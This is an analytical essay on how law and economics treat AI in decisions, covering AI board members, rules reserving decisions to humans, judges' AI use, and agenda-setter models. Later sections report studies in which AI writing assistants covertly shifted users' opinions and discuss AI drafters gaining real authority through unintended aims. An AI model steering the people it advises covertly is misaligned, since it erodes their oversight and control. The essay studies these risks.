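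The problem in Newark was that a company costs little to set up, so a person who wants more votes can create more voters without impersonating anyone. Copying software costs even less. This is a reason to reserve the vote for humans that is separate from accountability and mercy. Equal votes mean something only if nobody can manufacture voters, and new human voters are slow and expensive to produce. The reason would hold even if an AI voter were wiser than any resident. It is weaker against an AI proxy that casts one existing person's single vote, because the number of votes stays the same.

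### Company directors

Section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. That excludes other companies as well as AI systems. Britain's Companies Act 2006 required only that at least one director be a natural person, so a company could fill another seat.

Several firms have nonetheless announced AI board members. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said in 2014 that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Its managing partner later described VITAL as an observer. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced a system called SKAI as a voting member of its board.

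Under current law, a Delaware company could not copy the Kazakh arrangement, but it could copy the one in Abu Dhabi, because an observer is not a director. The lack of a vote may matter less than it seems. Deep Knowledge Ventures said it would not make an investment that VITAL's analysis did not support, which effectively gave VITAL a veto, a power few human directors have.

Delaware's rule has stronger legal backing than the rules for mayors and ministers, because directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty and shareholders can sue them. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the state's supreme court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without properly informing themselves. A board that approved whatever its AI observer suggested without examining it would risk the same criticism. But the threat has been weaker since 1986, when the Delaware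 legislature let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have done so. Directors can also defend themselves by showing that they relied in good faith on company records or on experts they chose with reasonable care. How far that defence covers reliance on an AI system is unsettled.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have tried to settle the question by denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, as well as in things such as plants, bodies of water and the weather. Much of this legislation was aimed at campaigners who want legal rights for rivers, and AI was included incidentally.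 A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property and serving as company directors or officers.

These laws prevent courts and agencies from treating an AI system as having rights in its own name, so it could not own a house, sue a neighbour or claim a seat on a council. They also keep responsibility with people, because a developer cannot easily shift blame to a program that the law does not hold responsible. This addresses Pope Leo XIV's worry about AI personhood.

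But none of the cases above depended on personhood. Miller and Endacott were legally persons and eligible to stand. An AI observer on a board needs no rights, and a company managed by software is already a legal person, whether or not the software is. Diella is the hardest case for supporters of these laws, because Albania's court agreed with them that an AI program is not a person and left the decrees in force for that reason.

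## Rules that a human must decide, and how courts tell whether one did

Albania's Constitutional Court could deal with Diella without finding out whether any official had thought about a tender. Under a rule that a human must decide, a court may have to examine how an official reasoned or may only have to read the statute, depending on how the rule is drafted.

### What the laws reserve

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars solely automated decisions but allows wide exceptions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union reproduces in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A machine may decide alone if a contract makes that necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the outcome after the machine has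 decided, but no human has to be involved unless someone asks.

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, as printed in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated administrative act only where another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the facts meet the law's conditions. It has a margin of assessment when it has room to judge whether the facts meet a vague condition, such as a candidate's suitability for a post.

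A Bundestag document gives an example from aviation. Even with a planned change to the aviation act, officials could not yet automate notices charging certain fees, because the fee regulation set a range and someone had to choose a figure within it. A court can check whether a regulation leaves such a choice without asking what the official was thinking. The weakness of this test is that the government can remove the need for a human by replacing the range with a fixed fee. The rule also allows software to propose the figure, as long as an official makes the final decision.

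Article 47 of the French data protection act restricts what judges may rely on, using wording that Forteza (2018) proposed to a National Assembly committee in *Amendement n° CL104*. Courts may not base a decision that involves assessing a person's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For other decisions with significant effects, the amendment ruled out such processing only as the *sole* basis. So a French judge should not base a sentence on a risk score even after reading the whole file. Wisconsin's supreme court was more permissive in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let sentencing judges consider a risk score provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The French rule does not cover software that summarises filings or drafts text without profiling anyone, which is most of what courts now want AI for.

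Italy's Law 132 of 2025 has the broadest wording. Article 15 reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). AI may still help organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle ancillary administration, under rules the justice ministry sets. Elsewhere in public administration, Article 14 limits AI to supporting a person who keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result.

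The Supreme People's Court of China adopted a similar principle in a December 2022 opinion. Under it, AI may not decide cases in place of judges however far the technology advances, its output is for reference only, and users may stop relying on it at any time. But the opinion also encourages courts to use AI to review evidence, find similar cases, draft documents and warn when a judgment departs from earlier ones. A judge is free to ignore such a warning, but may be reluctant to do so if superiors can also see it.

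The EU AI Act comes closest to a general rule reserving decisions for judges in *Recital 61*, under which "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret an act but imposes no duty of its own. The binding provision, *Article 14*, requires companies to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

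Article 14 requires an actual human judgment only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law may exempt police and border authorities from this requirement. For other uses, a system can meet the design standard because its overseer could override it, even if the overseer never does. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also describes the split of responsibility between a system's builder and its user as asymmetric. The Act makes the builder responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the user decides how many files each reviewer gets in a day.

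The Act does not ban AI from drafting judgments. In its worked examples, the European Commission classes tools that draft a court's reasoning and decision, or rulings on small claims, as high-risk, so companies may sell them if the tools meet the requirements. Software that transcribes hearings, anonymises judgments or corrects a judge's style falls outside the high-risk rules. So does a program that checks a judge's finished draft against the file and points out missed facts, as long as it does not suggest how to resolve them. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

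### When a credit score is the decision

The most important ruling on Article 22 came from a dispute about a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay and passes it to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

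If that was right, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in December 2023, in these steps.

1. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, when it is based solely on automated processing, and when it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The regulation does not define "decision", but its preamble includes measures that significantly affect a person. The term is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability.
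3. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's profiling was automated.
4. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, and that too low a score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly.
5. Where a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 prohibits it unless one of the exceptions applies.

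The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to applicants, and the bank would have to but generally could not. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. This partly answers Huq's objection to a right that depends on scattered individuals, since a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint.

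The ruling is attractive because a court can compare the scores with the outcomes, without having to know what a loan officer was thinking. But the judges set no threshold for "strongly", and, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, they relied on the referring court's account of how lenders behave. The ruling is easy to apply when a score settles almost every application, but it is much less clear what a court should do when lenders follow the score four times out of five.

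People can also agree with a system's recommendations often because they review them carefully. That possibility matters less in credit decisions, where the applicant is mainly complaining about the score, than in court, where the judge has a duty to think the case through. Still, the reasoning should worry any company that sells recommendations to a welfare office. If officials nearly always follow them, the company may legally be the one making the decisions, even though an official signs every letter.

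### What counts as human involvement

The ruling did not settle how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. On a literal reading, one click might be enough. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing "without human intervention" but does not specify how good the intervention has to be.

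Europe's data protection authorities had tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply the machine's result without actually influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. To count, the review has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This standard is usually called meaningful human involvement, a phrase Britain has since put into its own legislation, in *Automated individual decision-making*.

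The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court concluded that the human review was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had talked to the drivers. The court expected Uber to produce the evidence, which was decisive because the drivers could not have proved what happened inside the company.

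An inspector can check most of these criteria, such as whether the reviewer has the file and the power to say no, without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. The 2018 list omits time for review, but the Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts, adopted in December 2025, include it. *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (Iannone, 2026) summarises the guidelines as saying that supervision requires training, access to the sources, adequate time for checking and a real possibility of departing from the output. A reviewer who has all of these may still approve a file unread, but not because the organisation failed to provide them.

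### "The one who decides must hear"

American courts faced the same problem long before computers. In 1933 Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, set the maximum rates that agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if the allegation was true.

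He allowed an examiner to take the evidence and subordinates to sift and analyse it, so long as the person who decided then considered and appraised it. Wallace did not have to sit through the hearings. An AI summary fits this scheme fairly well if the official then weighs the evidence, but under the 1936 ruling the official cannot just sign the decision.

Wallace then testified that he had read parts of the bulky record to get a general sense of it, taken the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. Many officials who now approve machine recommendations do far less. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether Wallace had done enough. In 1938 it struck down the order because the agencies had not had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case.

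When the dispute returned in 1941, the court said that Wallace should never have been questioned about how thoroughly he studied the record, because judges cannot be questioned that way and officials deserve the same respect. The *Morgan* cases therefore require officials to think about their decisions but largely exclude the best evidence of whether they did. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the court allowed such questions given strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour, but someone who suspects only inattention will rarely have that evidence.

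AI tools might change this, because they can keep records. A log may show that an official opened a recommendation for eleven seconds and changed nothing. Iannone, an appeal judge in Naples, wants courts to keep the prompts, outputs and checks for significant uses of AI, but would ban any use of the logs to profile individual judges. It is unsettled whether an American litigant could obtain such a log. The government would surely cite the 1941 ruling to oppose disclosure, although reading a log is much less intrusive than making a cabinet secretary testify.

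English law is less strict about who personally makes a decision. During the Second World War, the Commissioners of Works requisitioned a food factory from a company called Carltona, which objected that an official had made the decision instead of the minister. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected the objection because no minister could attend personally to so much business. The official's decision is legally the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

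The doctrine has limits, and courts are more likely to require a particular person to make the decision when the power is more serious. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, under an order that the Secretary of State had not personally considered. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the detention was unlawful because the legislation required the Secretary of State to decide personally, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

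*Carltona* does not obviously extend to software, since it relieves a minister of considering a matter personally because an accountable official has considered it. When Parliament wanted computers to decide social security claims, it legislated expressly instead of relying on the doctrine. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to take decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

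An Australian case shows what can happen without such a provision. In 2014 the tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter, generated from a template, that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and waive further interest. He paid the lump sum, but the tax office then said that the official responsible had never decided to waive the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) a majority of the Full Federal Court agreed, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The third judge dissented, warning that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation. Requiring a human mental process worked against the taxpayer here because it let the tax office disown its own letter.

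### Judges who sign what a party wrote

Busy judges often ask the winning side to draft the findings. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge told the parties that Phyllis Anderson had won her sex discrimination claim against the city, which had passed her over for a less experienced man to run its recreation programme. The judge then asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings and let the city respond. An appeals court thought the findings needed closer scrutiny because the winner's lawyer had drafted them, and it reversed them.

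The Supreme Court restored the judgment. It criticised judges who adopt a party's findings word for word, but held that even those findings are the court's own and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. It also saw signs of independent thought in Anderson's case, because the judge had announced the outcome first, invited objections and varied the wording.

Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013). A trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his reasons almost verbatim from the plaintiffs' submissions. The court presumed he had done his job, and held that copying alone did not rebut that presumption. A challenger must show that a reasonable observer would conclude that the judge had not put their mind to the issues.

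Judges may copy from an interested party's proposed findings, but the other side knows who wrote them and can attack them before the judge signs, as the city could in *Anderson*. Nobody can respond to a draft that a judge's chambers produced with a chatbot without telling the parties, even if the program is neutral. The presumption that judges do their own thinking also developed when writing hundreds of paragraphs took somebody a lot of work.

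### The autopen

A machine can also supply the signature while a human makes the decision. An autopen reproduces a person's signature in ink. In March 2025 President Trump declared that pardons issued by his predecessor, Joe Biden, were void because Biden had used one. The Justice Department had advised in 2005 that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix the signature, for instance by autopen, but may not delegate the decision to sign. If the same holds for pardons, the validity of Biden's depends on whether he made the decision to grant them, regardless of whether he used an autopen.

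Biden told the New York Times in July 2025 that he had made every clemency decision, but for some large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria and not each name. When late information from the prison service changed the lists, his staff ran the final version through the autopen without going back to him. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee argued in October 2025 that autopen actions were void without a written record, made at the time, of the president's approval. But a president can decide orally, so a missing record is weak evidence that nobody decided.

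A president who sets a standard and leaves others to apply it has decided something, and government could hardly work otherwise. If software applied the same standard to 2,500 prisoners' files, the president would have decided just as much. But no accountable official would have looked at any individual prisoner's case, whereas the English court in *Carltona* was comfortable with delegation because an accountable official had considered the case before it.

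### Judges who use AI

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (June 2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals vacated a divorce order that relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, and the court fined him $2,500 for more bogus citations in the appeal. The appeals judges suspected that AI had been used. The trial judge had signed a proposed order, as judges have long done, but that practice depends on lawyers citing real cases.

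Weeks later two federal judges, Judge Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings of their own. Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and included quotations that did not appear in them. Neals explained that his intern had used ChatGPT, against the policy of his chambers, and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

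No court had to rule on whether Neals or Wingate had made the decisions himself, because both withdrew the documents. Opposing lawyers caught the errors by looking up citations. Checking citations would not expose a judge who signs an error-free AI draft without reading it, and such drafts are getting easier to produce.

Colombia's Constitutional Court has addressed whether a judge who consulted a chatbot still made the decision himself. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena ruled that an autistic child's insurer had to cover the costs of his therapy, and included his exchange with ChatGPT in the judgment. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted the chatbot. The order of events is a sensible test, but it is hard to verify unless the judge is as open as this one was.

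Guidance for justice systems has mostly come after people started using AI. Iannone cites a UNESCO survey of people working in justice systems in 96 countries, in which 44% already used AI for work and only 9% had received training or institutional guidance. The rules issued since then hold judges responsible for whatever they sign, but differ on almost everything else.

The US federal courts' interim guidance allows AI tools but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to them, including deciding cases, and tells users to verify their output. Judges in England and Wales may use AI to summarise, but their guidance advises against using it for legal research and analysis. It does not generally require them to disclose AI use, though one tax judge did so in 2025, stating in his ruling that he had used AI to summarise the documents and had checked the result. California required its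 courts to either ban generative AI or adopt a policy on it by December 2025. Under the state's model policy, staff must disclose AI use only when material for the public consists entirely of AI output, so a judge can avoid disclosure by editing a sentence. Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public.

Italy has the most detailed rules. The judiciary's governing council, the CSM, issued its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025) and revised them in July 2026, after the justice ministry had begun a trial of Microsoft's Copilot. The revised version, *Aggiornamento delle raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2026), lets magistrates use Copilot on case files to sort documents, summarise filings, compare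 the parties' positions to identify what is in dispute, and fill in standard forms such as European arrest warrants. They may not have it formulate the operative part of a ruling or entrust the drafting to it. A magistrate must check every output, and in structured workflows the software must stop until the magistrate validates the step.

The CSM had reason to be careful, because during a cataloguing exercise Copilot added a nonexistent town to a list of properties, even though users had told it to rely only on the documents supplied. The council concluded that the standard version of Copilot is not an adequate long-term tool for courts, and complained that lawyers often have better tools.

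Iannone doubts that reconstructing a case can be separated from judging it as cleanly as the council's list implies. Whoever arranges the filings and summarises the parties' positions influences what the judge notices first. She would keep these uses but require work at the checkpoints that someone can verify, such as comparing an extract with its source, because clicking "continue" doesn't prove that anyone checked anything. That is a better test than a signature, but it takes up some of the time that the software was supposed to save.

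The consequences for an Italian judge who ignores these rules are less clear. Article 15 contains no penalty and does not settle whether a ruling written by AI stands. In Italy only conduct listed in legislation is a disciplinary offence, so a breach of ethical rules is not automatically one (Sanlorenzo, 2026, *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale*). Lawyers are more exposed. In June 2026 Italy's Court of Cassation held that citing precedents invented by AI justifies a heavier financial penalty when the court rejects an appeal as inadmissible, because whoever signs the document remains responsible for checking it.

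## How the one who drafts the options gains power over the one who chooses

Iannone worries that whoever arranges a case file influences what the judge notices. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1970s. Someone who chooses among options that another person wrote shares power with that person, and political scientists call the writer's share agenda control. The writer has this power mainly when the chooser can only accept or refuse, or when the chooser is free to choose anything but knows too little to use that freedom.

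### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models places where officials propose a budget and residents vote for or against it. If residents reject the proposal, the law sets a fallback, called the reversion point, such as last year's budget or no money at all. The officials want the largest possible budget, often because they believe in the service they run.

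Suppose one person has to approve a level of spending between 0 and 100. Their ideal is 50, and the further a level is from 50, the more they dislike it. The drafter wants 100.

1. The reversion point is 20, which is 30 below the chooser's ideal.
2. The chooser will therefore accept anything up to 80, which is 30 above it.
3. The drafter proposes 80, and the chooser accepts.

The chooser gains nothing from this deal, because 80 is exactly as bad for them as 20. (The model assumes that people who are indifferent vote yes.) If the reversion point is 40, the chooser will refuse anything above 60, so the drafter gets only 60. If the chooser can amend the proposal freely, they change it to 50, regardless of what the drafter wants or where the reversion point is.

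People can therefore be worse off when they have more to approve. Romer and Rosenthal show that voters may do better when officials can levy some tax without asking them. If voters must approve every dollar, rejecting a budget means no service at all, and officials can use that prospect to get a large budget passed. Similarly, a highway department that offers to replace a bridge can win approval for a more expensive one if the old bridge is in bad shape.

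The chooser in this model knows what they want, understands the proposal and can refuse it, but still ends up with 80. Europe's data protection authorities were therefore right to ask whether a reviewer can *change* a decision, since a person who can only refuse it may have much less influence than the law seems to give them.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test of the model. Many of its school districts needed voters to approve their budgets each year, and a formula based on the district's 1916 spending set the reversion point. The resulting amount was enough to run the schools in some districts but not in others.

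Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 school districts that voted on budgets in 1971 and estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to stay open. Where the funding that would remain if voters rejected the budget fell just short of that amount, officials proposed budgets about 14% higher than where it was just above. Closure was a real threat, since some districts had closed their schools for several months after voters refused a budget.

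Officials gained even more from what voters did not know. Voters behaved as if state aid did not exist, so officials could add it to the local budget with almost no reduction in local taxes. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by roughly 30%. Officials could also submit another proposal if voters rejected the first. Voters in 69 districts passed the first proposal, while the other 42 districts needed two to four votes. In 19 of those 42, the second proposal was as large as the first or slightly larger.

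A later change in Oregon law provides stronger evidence. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a no vote. Voters did better even though they gained no new right to draft or amend budgets.

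*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, within limits not yet known at the time, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

### When the chooser knows less than the drafter

The right to amend helps choosers only if they know what to change. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997) models a superior who can overrule a subordinate at any time. Several projects are possible, and at first they all look alike. The superior learns what each is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*.

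An informed superior picks the project they like best. An uninformed superior accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could land on a terrible project, while the proposal benefits the superior on average. The subordinate therefore has real authority when only the subordinate is informed. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is.

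A minister who has spent 20 years in a field might have an *E* of 0.9, and her new assistant an *e* of 0.5. The assistant's real authority is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. An official with a long queue of files might have an *E* of only 0.05, and an AI that has read all of them an *e* of 0.98. The AI's real authority is then 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. The official has the same legal power as the minister, but the AI's proposal decides the matter about 93 times in 100.

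These probabilities are not fixed, since a superior can decide to study harder. Let *B* be what the best project is worth to the superior, and let α be the share of *B* that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. The superior then gains (1 − α*e*)*B* by being informed. With a mediocre subordinate, for whom α and *e* are both 0.5, the gain is 75% of *B*. If α is 0.9 and *e* is 0.98, it is about 12%. So a superior has less reason to check a subordinate who is well informed and mostly wants the same things. This is a sensible use of time, but it means that the best advisers gain real authority fastest. Overload and urgent deadlines also shift real authority to subordinates, because they make checking harder.

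This argument assumes that an uninformed superior accepts the proposal. Aghion and Tirole note that the superior might not if the subordinate could favour a project that would harm the superior. The superior can then withhold approval until the subordinate supplies verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. Judge Wingate's new practice of having staff attach a copy of every cited case works this way. The practice takes much less work than redoing the research, but it catches only errors that the attachments can reveal.

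The model also gives superiors a reason to avoid overruling human subordinates, who put less effort into finding good projects when they expect to be overruled. Software doesn't need this encouragement, but the human who works alongside it may lose interest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model by the economist Susan Athey and co-authors, in which workers "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI frequently decides. An organisation may then do best to leave the decision with people even if the AI predicts better, because people who expect to decide keep gathering information that the AI lacks. This argument for reserving some decisions to humans rests on efficiency rather than on dignity or mercy.

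### When the drafter is an AI

An AI that prepares options for an official may know the file far better than the official, who may have time only to approve its draft or send it back. How much power the official loses depends partly on whose aims the AI serves. If it serves the official's, it will propose what the official would prefer. But it might also serve the aims of the department that set it up or the company that trained it, or aims it picked up in training that nobody intended. Lobbyists who write bills for legislators are in a similar position, but everyone knows they work for a client.

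Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI that companies buy from outside suppliers. The buyer can write instructions and the employee can word the question, but only the supplier controls the training that limits how far the recommendations can change. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after it was trained to follow values Meta chose. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. The training also changed which groups the model favoured when it ranked the interests of those affected by a business decision.

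Some of that rigidity is useful, since a buyer would not want an AI that drops its safety advice as soon as someone mentions a deadline. Park accepts that the same limits block both harmful and legitimate recommendations. But a minister who thinks an AI is weighing tenants' and landlords' interests afresh may be getting a balance that the supplier chose years earlier for everyone.

A second drafter can help the chooser. Suppose another adviser, who wants spending of 0, can also make a proposal. If the first offers 80, the second can win with 21, which is slightly closer to the chooser's preferred 50. The first then has to offer less than 79, and the bidding pushes both towards 50. A second adviser who also wants 100 would not help, because both can offer 80, unless they had another reason to compete, such as wanting to keep the chooser's business. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition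 for the drafter's position would remove all of its power or only some.

Two AI systems from different companies may be a weak check on each other. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues, then gave them an AI's version to edit until it reflected their opinion. Other people read both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted versions made their writers seem more extreme, more confident and more optimistic. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek mostly distorted readers' impressions in the same direction, and no two of them ever had significant effects in opposite directions. The study concerned style and opinion, not official advice, but it suggests that an office gains less than it might expect by buying a second model.

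Asking for opposed drafts may work better. Park cites a 1999 paper by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who argued that advocates give selective information but that competition between them limits this. An official can now ask AI for the best case against a recommendation and get an answer in seconds, which used to require another member of staff. If one model writes both cases, though, anything it has missed will be missing from both.

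How much a right to amend helps the chooser also depends on how hard it is to use. In the earlier example, the chooser could amend the draft without effort and got 50. Suppose instead that the chooser dislikes rewriting the draft as much as moving 10 points away from their ideal. They will then accept anything between 40 and 60, and a drafter who knows this proposes 60. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts a workplace where staff can question an AI's recommendations before a manager decides with one where the same recommendations become default assignments that employees must justify overriding. In the second workplace, the AI's proposal has become the reversion point. Nevada's plan for unemployment claims comes close to this, since a referee who disagrees has to revise the ruling, and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

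AI can also make drafts easier to amend. An official who knows what change they want can have the whole document redrafted in a minute. Yet people often leave drafts alone even when changing them is easy. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time, and about half of those who did said that it expressed their opinion better, so the low editing rate does not prove that they were careless. But it does mean that an official's right to amend a draft gives a court little evidence of whether they used it.

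Attaching an explanation or a confidence score to the draft may not help much either. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that such information has not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together.

### An adviser who shares the chooser's aims

The obvious objection is that a good adviser takes nothing away from the chooser. If the drafter also wants 50, the chooser gets 50 whatever the reversion point, without having to amend the proposal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate with an α of 1 may hold nearly all the real authority, and the superior still gets the best project whenever the subordinate finds it. People employ lawyers and accountants to get advice that serves their goals. An official who follows such advice seems to give up some work but no power worth keeping.

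This is right about a single decision if the aims match, but the official has to know that they do. Suppose the AI is informed 98% of the time and the official believes that α is 1. Checking then seems to gain only 2% of *B*, so the official stops. If α is really 0.5, checking would have gained 51%. By stopping, the official loses the checks that might have corrected the mistaken belief. An official could guard against this by checking a few files at random, including ones where the advice looks fine, but someone has to pay for checks that usually find nothing.

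Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) argue in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that accurate advice from an AI with no aims of its own can still make decisions worse, because it may lead people to stop looking for more information too early.

In the paper's example, a doctor decides whom to treat. Treatment is worth 3 to the 10% of patients who are severely ill and 1 to the 30% at low risk, but it does harm worth 3 to the remaining 60%. The doctor can learn more about each patient, but this takes effort. Working alone, the doctor finds the effort worthwhile, and the resulting decisions are worth about 0.36 per patient. If an AI identifies every severe case but gives no information about the other patients, the doctor treats the severe cases and no longer finds it worthwhile to investigate anyone else. All the low-risk patients then go without a treatment that would have helped them, and the average value falls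 to 0.30 per patient.

A perfect AI would raise it to 0.60. The harm occurs when the AI's advice is good enough that the doctor stops investigating, but too weak to make up for what the investigation would have found. The doctor saves some effort and may be content, while the patients bear the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states of the world, such as an applicant who either qualifies or does not. With three or more states, it can happen but does not have to. They assume a chooser who reasons flawlessly about when to stop investigating, so the result does not depend on laziness or excessive trust in machines. Their mathematical model cannot show how often this happens in real offices.

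Another reply is that reading the draft may change the chooser's aims, which both models treat as fixed before the draft arrives. If the draft moves the chooser's ideal from 50 to 60, an adviser who proposes 60 will appear to share the chooser's aims perfectly.

### Writing assistants that shift the writer's views

One experiment provides evidence that whoever drafts the options can influence the person choosing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it up to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the assistant that favoured social media said social media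 was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way.

Haste explains only part of the assistant's influence. People who finished quickly followed it more closely, but even those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences wrote posts that favored its view. Only 30% of people whose own views differed from the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, and only 10% of those who agreed with it did.

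Newer studies with larger samples have found similar effects. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, on standardised testing in schools, slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. About 30% of these users accepted none of the suggested words, but their views shifted too. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

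The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. They warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. This weakens the case for laws that rely on disclosure or on making human reviewers aware of automation bias.

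In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI assistant influences writers, using logs from 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 writers who watched replays of their own sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then judged the suggested idea and built on it instead of searching their memory for one of their own. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit. In the setter model's terms, they had an unlimited right to amend, but the assistant still set much of the agenda.

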